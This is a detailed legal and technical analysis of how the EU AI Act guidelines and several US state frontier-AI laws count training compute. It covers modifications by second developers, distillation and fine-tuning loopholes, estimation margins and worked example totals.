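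When a company becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model, its documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the full duties for that class. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

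The EU rules leave a gap when the original model is just below the threshold. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but B used less than one third of A's compute, so B is not normally a provider. The lifecycle rule covers only A's own work, so A does not have to count B's addition. On this reading, neither company has systemic-risk duties for a model whose weights took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If B added 4 × 10^24 instead, it would become a provider, and the rule on reused weights would give its model a total of 1.3 × 10^25.

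The guidelines also do not specify whether several smaller modifications by the same outside company add up. A company that retrains a model three times, using one fifth of the original compute each time, uses three fifths in total, but each round counted separately falls below the one-third threshold. Because that threshold is only indicative, the Commission could assess the overall change instead.

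It can also be unclear who modified a model. A customer may fine-tune a model through the original provider's online service without holding the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If it treated the original provider as the modifier, the customer's fine-tuning would become part of the original model's lifecycle.

### Whether a second developer inherits compute in the states

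The counting sentence in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), like those in the other two state laws, refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Law firm and policy summaries tend not to address whose compute this includes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a cumulative count of initial training and later changes, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois rule similarly. Neither distinguishes a developer's own earlier model from someone else's.

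The definition of a frontier model supports inheritance. It counts the compute used to train a model, whoever trained it, and refers to "a" preceding model rather than one of the developer's own. It also requires the original training run to be counted, and a model built on another company's weights also has an original run.

However, the better reading of "frontier developer" is that a second developer does not become one through inherited compute. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification. A company that downloads finished weights has not performed the operations that produced them. A regulator could reply that the specification includes the original training run, and that building on the weights is a way of using that compute, but this stretches the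 ordinary meaning of the words.

Illinois leaves more room for a developer to count compute inherited from someone else's model. The engrossed version of SB 315 defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but it does not require that person to have supplied all of the power. A Senate amendment would have added that the original developer is not responsible for a version modified by an unaffiliated person, and that the modifier is a frontier developer if it meets the definition for that version. The engrossed definition does not include this language, which would still have left open whether the modifier could meet the definition with inherited compute.

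The shared sentence fits poorly when several companies work on a model in turn. Suppose A trains a model, B modifies it and C modifies B's version. On the inheritance reading, C must count A's original run and its own changes. But if "the developer" means C, the sentence does not expressly include B's changes, because C did not apply them. A regulator could still count B's work, because the listed items are a minimum, but this odd omission suggests that the drafters were thinking of one developer improving its own model.

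The position is clearer for the original developer, which does not have to add an outsider's changes to its own total because it did not apply them. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the California bill, raises the related question of whether the original developer must update its transparency report when an unaffiliated company substantially changes the model. The commentary notes that the original developer may not know about the change.

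The rules may also differ when companies cooperate. California combines the revenue of affiliated companies to decide whether a developer is large, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision for their compute. The New York State Senate's amended text defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so New York could argue that two companies that deliberately split a training run are one person. SB 53 itself contains no such definition.

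New York's Department of Financial Services could settle the question of inheritance by rulemaking. In California, settling it would probably take a court or new legislation because, as the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records, lawmakers removed a power for the Attorney General to make adjustments by regulation.

### One model, two companies

Suppose company A releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company B adds another 2 × 10^25. Suppose also that every operation counts under each law, so that any difference in the totals comes only from how the laws add up compute.

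In the EU, A's model is well above 10^25, so the Commission presumes that it has systemic risk. B used less than one third of A's total (3 × 10^25), so it is not normally a provider, even though it used twice the compute that would create the presumption for a model trained from scratch. If A had kept its total secret and B could not estimate it, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same work would make B a provider of a model with systemic risk.

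Under the state laws, A's own model is below the 10^26 threshold and is not covered. B's total is 1.1 × 10^26 if A's compute counts toward it and 2 × 10^25 if it does not. The better reading of the California and New York texts seems to be that the combined model may be a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. If A had done the extra training itself, it would clearly be a frontier developer.

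The results change with the amount of compute that B adds:

| Compute B adds | EU, A's total known | EU, A's total unknown | State total if inherited | State total if not inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Below one-third mark | Above substitute mark | 9.5 × 10^25, below threshold | 5 × 10^24, below threshold |
| 2 × 10^25 | Below one-third mark | Above substitute mark | 1.1 × 10^26, above threshold | 2 × 10^25, below threshold |
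| 4 × 10^25 | Above one-third mark | Above substitute mark | 1.3 × 10^26, above threshold | 4 × 10^25, below threshold |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | Above one-third mark | Above substitute mark | 2 × 10^26, above threshold | 1.1 × 10^26, above threshold |

### The separate fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047

California's legislature had already written a more explicit rule for second developers. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047, had a main test of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, and it treated the fine-tuner as the developer of a new covered model. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, had the same fine-tuning threshold but no $10 million test.

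The second developer needed to count only its own compute, which made the rule easier to apply than one based on inherited compute, but it still had to know whether the starting model was covered. In the example of A and B, A's 9 × 10^25 model was not covered, so the fine-tuning threshold would not have applied to B however much compute B added.

SB 1047 set a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, while the EU threshold is one third of the original model's training compute. The two are close for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, where the EU threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27, the EU threshold rises to about 3.3 × 10^26, while the SB 1047 threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10^25, or 3 percent of the original compute. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the SB 1047 threshold.

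The bill also had a category, "covered model derivative," for copies and smaller modifications. But its clause on smaller fine-tuning jobs covered only jobs that cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, probably because of a drafting mistake.

### Loopholes through fine-tuning and reused models

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined how developers could use cumulation rules to stay below a threshold. They compared the AI Act with Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 before the Commission published its guidelines.

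In their first loophole, a developer trains a model with less compute than the threshold, then fine-tunes it on general data, again using less than the threshold. The two runs together may exceed it. They found the Executive Order unclear on whether developers must add the runs together, and thought the AI Act probably required it. SB 1047 would not have covered this route, because its fine-tuning threshold applied only to models already covered.

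Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. Counting the runs together prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting a large retraining job into smaller ones. They would not count all fine-tuning because it typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, and there are too many modified models for regulators to track. Hugging Face alone held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

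The 15 percent figure comes from published scaling-law data on a language model's prediction error, or loss. In those data the random variation in loss is about 1 percent, so a fall of about 2 percent is a statistically reliable improvement. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, the increase in compute needed for that improvement is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 percent. By the same formula, adding one third more compute reduces the loss by about 4 percent. The Commission's mark therefore corresponds to roughly twice the smallest improvement that their method can detect.

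B's addition in the earlier example is 22 percent of A's compute, so this proposal would count it even though B is below the EU threshold. The proposal is weaker for efficient post-training methods, because a rule based on average prediction error would leave out the changes they make. The paper cites one technique that greatly improves performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. The reasoning training that probably turned GPT-4o into o1 also appears to have used less than 15 percent.

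The second loophole is reusing what an earlier model has learned. Besides distillation, this includes kickstarting, in which the student may surpass its teacher, and reincarnation, which speeds up reinforcement learning by starting from previously trained agents. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to about ten. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and release only a student that falls below the threshold.

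The tenfold estimate is uncertain. Some of the evidence concerns a model's size rather than its training compute, and some comes from reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models. In one set of language-model experiments in the paper, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. The authors acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure these reductions.

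They suggest that regulators could either cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The Commission's later guidelines adopt neither proposal.

The state laws partly cover a teacher model that is never released. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model, and a large frontier developer must assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But a student model is a frontier model only if its own compute exceeds the threshold. If it does not, releasing it does not require a transparency report. In the EU, a model can count as placed on the market when a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. The guidelines do not specify whether generating a student's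 training data is such a process.

The paper also covers model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to an existing model and trains the larger network. It reports that this takes 20 to 76 percent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Under the EU rule on reused weights, the provider must add the smaller model's compute to the total. The rule prevents providers from splitting one large total into two smaller ones, but it does not correct for the compute saved by expansion.

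### New York's repealed distillation clause

New York's original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), adopted a version of the first remedy. It covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from such a model if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million, regardless of how many operations its training used.

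The Act based cost on average US cloud prices and included only the final training run, so on a literal reading the $5 million test left out the cost of running the teacher to generate data. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. At that price, $5 million buys roughly 5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have covered student models trained with about one twentieth of the main threshold's compute.

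The clause had its own limits. It defined distillation as supervised learning that trains a smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to a larger one. A developer could have argued that the clause didn't apply because its student model was noticeably weaker, or because it had used the teacher only to score attempts in reinforcement learning. The clause also required a teacher that met the main test, so a model distilled from another distilled model fell outside it. The Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company that spent $6 million on distilling someone else's model would have produced a frontier model without becoming a large developer.

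Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause and the dollar-cost threshold. The New York State Senate's amending text confirms this. It repeals the original article and replaces its definitions with California's wording, which does not mention distillation. New York's law now covers a student model only if it meets the general threshold of more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how much compute its teacher used.

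The amendment also removed a rule in the original Act that made a company the large developer of a frontier model if it bought full intellectual property rights to the model. The amended Act requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but the definition of a frontier developer still depends on training a frontier model. A buyer that has never trained one therefore seems to have no developer duties, at least until it starts training one.

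## How the rules let developers estimate operations

Two developers who agree on which stages and runs count can still report different totals for identical models, because each has to choose an estimation method, make assumptions about its chips, and decide how to treat different kinds of arithmetic. The EU guidelines address all of these choices, though not always clearly, while the American state laws leave most of them to the developer.

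### The Commission's 30 percent margin

Annex A.2 of the European Commission's guidelines lets providers use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. It expects providers to document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty. Providers can also combine methods, for example by using the architectural formula for pre-training and chip-hours for reinforcement learning.

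The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, not of the true one. A report of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP is acceptable if the true total is between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. If the true total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, any report from 1.0 × 10^25 to about 1.9 × 10^25 is within the margin. Two providers with identical models could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

The annex has no instructions for cases where the margin extends across the threshold. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The guidelines require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks if its estimate meets the threshold, and to keep monitoring if it falls short. On that reading, this provider need not notify yet. But under the guidelines a provider may also have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that it is reasonably likely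 to meet the threshold, and an estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 with a wide margin comes close to meeting that condition.

The margin also gives providers no safe harbour. A provider that deliberately picks the lowest defensible figure is not using its best judgement. Article 51(2) depends on the computation actually used, so on a plain reading the presumption applies to a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP even if its provider honestly estimated less.

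Providers must give the total to two significant figures in their notifications, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how they estimated it. Rounding changes the figure by at most 5 percent, but a total of 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25 and no longer appears to exceed the threshold. If a provider argues that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, the Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold.

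Disputes over estimates will probably begin informally. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes answers from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to hold more after August 2026.

### What the state laws leave open

The counting sentence that California, New York and Illinois share lists training activities but prescribes no estimation method, error margin or rounding rule. New York's legislature was more specific about cost in the original RAISE Act, which tied its cost test to average US cloud prices. The state's Department of Financial Services could now prescribe a method for counting operations under its rulemaking power.

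Without such a rule, the natural reading is that a developer may use either the architectural or the hardware method and must be able to defend the result. Errors are riskier than in the EU because there is no stated margin. A developer that estimates 9.5 × 10^25 operations in good faith, but actually uses 1.05 × 10^26, has trained a frontier model under the statutory definition. The counting sentence makes no exception for good-faith errors, though good faith might influence a regulator's choice of penalty.

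A developer that also sells in the EU could reuse the method and records from its EU estimate, but it would need to adjust the total because the EU figure includes private synthetic data and leaves out stages that the state laws do not mention.

### Floating-point and integer operations

The EU and the states also count different operations. The AI Act counts floating-point operations, while the state laws count integer operations as well. Article 3(67) of the Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, "assignment" includes storing a value, which the usual formulas do not count. The European Commission uses those formulas without adding anything for assignments, so the word has had little practical effect.

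The difference would matter for a developer that did much of its training in low-precision integers. Suppose training a model takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations, of which 6 × 10^24 use integers. The American total includes all of them. On a literal reading of the EU Act, the total is 9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

The guidelines do not settle whether integer operations count. They tell providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". "All operations" could include integer operations, but the rest of the sentence suggests that the Commission was comparing floating-point formats with one another. The wording of the Act would support a provider that left out integer operations. The Commission could reply that the choice of number format should not let an equally capable model escape the threshold.

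Integer training is still unusual. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes 16-bit floating-point numbers as the industry standard and 8-bit ones as promising. The question is more likely to arise when developers generate synthetic data and rollouts. Developers often compress finished models into low-precision integers to run them more cheaply, and a compressed model can also generate training data. The EU counts the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data, but on the literal reading it would not count those that ran in integers.

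Some evidence supports counting operations in different floating-point formats equally. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed, but Erben and colleagues report that a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit model trained with the same number of operations. Counting 16-bit operations at half weight would therefore make the total a worse guide to capability. However, equal weighting lets a developer cross a threshold without using more chips or time, by switching to a format with fewer bits. A cluster that performs 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit numbers could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 in 8-bit numbers over the same period, enough to train on twice as much data.

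The same study makes a less convincing suggestion about BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions by restricting weights to very few values. It proposes lowering the coefficient in the architectural formula from 6 to as little as 0.16, which it gets by dividing 6 by 38.3, the ratio of the energy used by ordinary operations to that used by BitNet operations. But both the EU guidelines and the state laws count operations, and an addition is still one operation however little energy it uses. The energy figures are also for running a BitNet model, not training one.

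### Two estimates for one small model

One of the Commission's own examples for the 10^23 FLOP criterion shows how far apart two estimates can be. The model, which the annex calls Model H, has 1 billion parameters, and its developer reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips, made by Nvidia. The European Commission assumes a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent utilisation:

370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

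The guidelines give the result as 6.5 × 10^23. The Commission assumed the utilisation rather than taking it from the developer. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 percent for language models. At 35 percent, the total would be 30 percent lower, at 4.6 × 10^23, so an error in this one assumption can use up the entire margin.

Model H appears to be Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that Meta released in September 2024. The public model card, Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, gives the same number of hours on the same type of chip and a size of 1.23 billion parameters. It also gives the amount of pre-training data, up to 9 trillion tokens, which is enough for the architectural formula:

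6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is one tenth of the hardware estimate.

| Method | Assumption | Total for Llama 3.2 1B (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 50 percent utilisation | 6.6 × 10^23 | Above |
| Hardware | 35 percent utilisation | 4.6 × 10^23 | Above |
| Hardware | 20 percent utilisation | 2.6 × 10^23 | Above |
| Architecture | 9 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10^22 | Below |

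The choice of method therefore determines whether the model meets the Commission's indicative criterion. Both methods are permitted, but the two main estimates can't both be within 30 percent of the truth. The true total would be at most 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP if the lower estimate were that accurate, and at least 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP if the higher one were. The two would agree only if the chips had run at about 5 percent of their peak speed.

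Meta's card suggests several causes, but none of them alone explains the whole gap. The token count covers only pre-training, while the chip-hours cover all of the model's training. Post-training is unlikely to account for the difference, because it would have required about 80 trillion more tokens for a model this small.

Meta also distilled the model from two larger ones with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Running those larger models takes a lot of compute, but the card lists that work separately, at 86,000 chip-hours for the whole Llama 3.2 collection. Finally, Meta made the model by pruning, or removing parts of a larger network. Some tokens may have passed through the larger network, and the formula would miss that extra compute because it uses the final parameter count. To explain the whole gap at 50 percent utilisation, the network would have had to average about 12 billion parameters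 throughout training.

A comparison with Llama 3.2 3B, which appears on the same card, is more informative. It has 2.6 times as many parameters but took only 1.24 times as many chip-hours to train (460,000). If most of the time had gone to arithmetic on each model's own parameters, the hours should have risen roughly in proportion to model size. The extra 90,000 hours correspond to about 33 percent utilisation for the extra parameters, which is ordinary. If chip-hours rise linearly with model size, about 314,000 of the smaller model's 370,000 hours did not depend on its size.

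The pattern suggests that the chips spent most of those hours waiting or doing work other than updating the small model, though the calculation covers only two models and assumes that both trained on the same number of tokens. Waiting involves no operations, and the EU's narrower count for models without systemic risk covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The architectural estimate is therefore probably closer to the legal total than the Commission's own figure is.

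Such a large gap is unusual. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some inputs. They recommend a more detailed calculation when the results differ significantly. The Commission does not require providers to compare the methods.

### Where the architectural formula fails

For some dense language models, the European Commission offers the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, where "parameters" means the total number of parameters. That total overstates the number of operations for a mixture-of-experts model, so Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters. Their recommendation is consistent with the Commission's more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

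Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 21. If a model with these dimensions were trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP using active parameters, which is below the EU threshold, but 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP using total parameters, which is above both the EU and American thresholds.

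The opposite error, an undercount, can occur when a company fine-tunes a model with most of its parameters frozen, or left unchanged, and applies the formula only to the parameters it updates. Each token still passes through the whole network, and the error signal may have to travel back through the frozen layers. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter then takes about 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because only the calculation of its own correction is skipped. This undercount would make it too easy for an outside modifier to stay below the EU's one-third threshold.

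Long texts are another weak point, because the formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. In a standard transformer, this work is roughly the following fraction of the operations that the formula counts:

text length in tokens ÷ (12 × width),

where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. For a large model with a width of 16,000, texts of 8,000 tokens add about 4 percent. For a small model with a width of 2,000, texts of 128,000 tokens add more than five times the counted amount.

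A footnote in the European Commission's annex is meant to prevent this problem by limiting the formula to models whose parameter count is well above one twelfth of the input length in tokens. Using the parameter count seems to be a drafting error, since the one twelfth comes from a comparison between input length and the network's width. As written, the test would let developers use the formula for a model with a billion parameters and inputs of 100 million tokens.

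The omission has been small for large models so far. For Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger Meta model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed calculation. Only about 5 percent of that model's training used very long texts.

### What chip measurements include

A developer can also read its chips' hardware counters, which record the operations the chips execute. These counts include activation recomputation, which the architectural formula omits. If a developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the counters show about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

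A counter reading of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would then correspond to 9 × 10^24 by the formula. The EU guidelines exclude recomputation, so a provider can subtract the difference, which puts its model below the threshold. The state laws do not specify whether recomputation counts. With ten times as many operations, a developer could cite the formula's 9 × 10^25, and a regulator could argue that all 1.2 × 10^26 operations on the counters were used to train the model.

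The EU's hardware formula has a similar ambiguity, because the European Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it. In common monitoring tools, the term means the share of time a chip is running any task. That share can be close to 100 percent while the chip performs arithmetic at 40 percent of its peak speed. A provider that entered the monitoring tool's figure would then report about two and a half times the correct total.

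Engineers often use a different measure, model FLOP utilisation, which compares the number of tokens processed per second with the most that the chips could process for that model. It excludes recomputation, which suits the EU rule. However, developers usually calculate it from the architectural formula, by multiplying the token rate by 6 FLOP per parameter. Putting the result into the hardware formula then reproduces the architectural estimate, so a provider cannot present the second figure as independent confirmation of the first.

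Despite these problems, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique and does not require developers to reveal details of their architecture or data. The earlier *Please Report Your Compute* favoured the architectural method as generally more accurate, but it was written for researchers who publish their results. A regulator also has to check figures that companies want to keep confidential.

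The hardware method works best when every operation on a cluster counts toward the total. It can't separate tasks that share a chip, and it doesn't cover chips that another company operates, such as those used by a service that sells synthetic text. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques. The Commission's guidelines exclude several, including the training of reward models, so a provider that relies on chip-hours has to run the excluded work on separate machines, keep logs that distinguish it, or include it and accept a higher total.

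## One model counted under each rule

A hypothetical model shows how much the choice of counting rule can change a compute total. The example assumes that one developer trains the model from scratch, so the model inherits no compute from another company, and that the developer keeps its synthetic data private.

### The model and its operations

The model has 400 billion active parameters, and its developer pre-trains it on 25 trillion tokens. By the architectural formula, pre-training takes

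6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Some of those tokens are synthetic. A model with 500 billion parameters generated 20 trillion tokens, and the developer discarded some of them. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the whole batch took 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The pre-training figure covers training on the tokens the developer kept but not generating them, so the two amounts do not overlap.

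In reinforcement learning, the model generates 20 trillion tokens of rollouts and is trained on 5 trillion of them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on training models to solve hard problems, counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each sampled token and 6 for each token used in an update. At those rates, the rollouts take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the updates 1.2 × 10^25. Since the developer samples four tokens for every one it trains on, each token used in training takes 14 FLOP per parameter in total. The total would be 8 if the developer trained on every token it sampled, which is the case *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calculates.

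The developer uses another 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train reward models. The example leaves out the compute for running them, on the assumption that simple programs score most of the rollouts. To save memory, the developer also repeats the whole forward pass for all 30 trillion tokens used in pre-training and reinforcement-learning updates, which adds 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP added | Running total |
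|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 400 billion × 25 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 6 × 400 billion × 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 2 × 400 billion × 20 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 500 billion × 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Training reward models | Assumed | 0.5 × 10^25 | 1.13 × 10^26 |
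| Activation recomputation | 2 × 400 billion × 30 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.37 × 10^26 |

The highest total is 2.3 times the lowest. The American threshold of 10^26 falls between the totals in the third and fourth rows, so the model's status in the United States depends on what a regulator counts in addition to pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### Totals under each rule

The natural reading of the EU guidelines gives 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. This total includes pre-training, updates, rollouts and private synthetic data, but leaves out reward-model training and recomputation. The European Commission lists those last two as compute that "need not be included", so a provider may apparently add them if that is easier than separating them.

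The Commission presumes systemic risk on every reading, because pre-training alone is six times the EU threshold. The exact total matters mainly to other companies that modify the model, since they normally become providers if the modification uses more than one-third of that total. One-third is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP if the total includes synthetic data and 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP if it does not.

The dispute therefore decides only the developer's status in the United States. The natural reading of the sentence shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws counts the original training run and all the computing for reinforcement learning, including rollouts. This gives 8.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the laws' threshold. A developer could argue for 7.2 × 10^25 by counting only the operations that update the model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run,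 finds that existing training-compute thresholds do not address inference. This is too broad for the EU rule, because the guidelines count the forward passes that generate private synthetic data. It fits the state laws better, which is a reason to treat the inclusion of rollouts as an interpretation rather than settled law.

To bring the model within the state laws, a regulator that started from 7.2 × 10^25 would have to establish that more than one additional item counts. Adding only synthetic data gives 9.2 × 10^25, and adding only recomputation gives 9.6 × 10^25, both below the threshold. Adding rollouts gives 8.8 × 10^25, and then either synthetic data or recomputation is enough to cross the threshold. Adding reward-model training to rollouts gives only 9.3 × 10^25.

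The reason to recompute the total would probably be the choice of measurement method. If the developer reports 8.8 × 10^25 from the architectural formula, a regulator reading the hardware counters for the same stages would get 1.12 × 10^26.

| Rule | Reading | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Natural reading | 1.08 × 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
| EU guidelines | Same, if the developer publishes the synthetic data | 8.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
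| California, New York and Illinois | Parameter updates only | 7.2 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| California, New York and Illinois | Natural reading, with rollouts | 8.8 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| California, New York and Illinois | Rollouts and reward-model training | 9.3 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| California, New York and Illinois | Rollouts and synthetic data | 1.08 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| California, New York and Illinois | Rollouts and recomputation | 1.12 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
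| California, New York and Illinois | Rollouts, synthetic data and reward-model training | 1.13 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| California, New York and Illinois | Every operation in the example | 1.37 × 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Pre-training only | 6.0 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | All parameter updates | 7.2 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| 2025 export rule (rescinded) | Pre-training and later training, without rollouts | 7.2 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
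| 2025 export rule (rescinded) | Same, with rollouts | 8.8 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | Natural reading, with rollouts | 8.8 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 |

The lowest total was available only under the Executive Order, because it did not list which activities to count. This also meant that a regulator could have argued for the higher totals.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has almost the same sentence on counting compute as the state laws, but with "other substantial modification" in place of "other material modifications". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model weight and adding a feature.

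This definition works poorly in a counting rule, because a developer can release weights without performing any training operations. A developer could also argue that reinforcement learning before a first release should not count because it changes no existing deployment, which would cut the total to 6.0 × 10^25. That argument is weak because the bill expressly names reinforcement learning, but it is stronger for techniques the bill does not name, such as merging models. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications, and those criteria could resolve the problem.

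A developer at 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP can also do little more training before it reaches the state threshold. The original round of reinforcement learning took 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for rollouts and updates together. On the natural reading of the state laws, a second round 43 percent as large would bring the total to 10^26, even if the developer generated no more synthetic data. If the developer planned that second round from the start, the laws could apply when pre-training begins, because California and New York count the computing power a developer intends to use.

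### The effect of a 30 percent margin

If the provider reports 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, the EU's 30 percent margin means the true total can be anywhere from about 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.40 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but the American threshold falls inside it.

The state laws have no such margin. If a legislature adopted one, it would need to decide how to treat a model whose range includes 10^26. The simplest rule would be to use the developer's estimate, which here would make the model a frontier model. But if the true total is 1.08 × 10^26, an honest estimate of 8.3 × 10^25 is also within the margin, and the law would not cover a developer with that estimate.

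The legislature could instead require the developer to show that its total can't exceed the threshold, even if its estimate is off by the maximum error. Only developers with estimates up to about 7.7 × 10^25 would then be exempt. In the example, the developer would be exempt if it counted only parameter updates, but covered if it also counted rollouts.

If the burden were on the regulator instead, the regulator would need an estimate above about 1.43 × 10^26 to be sure that the true total exceeded 10^26. Even the highest total in the example, 1.37 × 10^26, would not be enough.

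The range around an estimate of 1.08 × 10^26 is about 6.5 × 10^25 wide, which equals the gap between the lowest and highest totals under the state laws (7.2 × 10^25 and 1.37 × 10^26). A clear list of which stages count would therefore leave much of the uncertainty in place if the law also accepted estimates this rough.

### Publishing synthetic data near the EU threshold

For a smaller model, the scope of the count can change the developer's position in the EU. Its developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data. A generator with 200 billion parameters would use that much compute to write 10 trillion tokens. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission presumes that the model has systemic risk.

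If the developer publishes the synthetic data, the total falls to 7 × 10^24 on a literal reading of the guidelines. The model has the same weights and abilities as before, but the presumption no longer applies. Even a 30 percent error would raise the total only to 9.1 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. The Commission would have to designate the model individually to bring it back into the systemic-risk class.

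The developer might not need to publish the whole dataset. The presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so removing 1 × 10^24 FLOP from the total would be enough to avoid it. If every token took the same compute to generate, the developer could do this by publishing a quarter of the dataset.

Suppose the developer used only 2 trillion of the 10 trillion generated tokens, published those and deleted the other 8 trillion. Generating the deleted tokens took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If that compute still counts because nobody outside the company can access those tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

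The Commission's reason for counting discarded private samples supports the lower total. If discards are a necessary part of producing the samples that a developer keeps, the compute used to generate the deleted tokens is part of producing the published set, and the exclusion for public data should cover it. The guidelines do not address this case directly.

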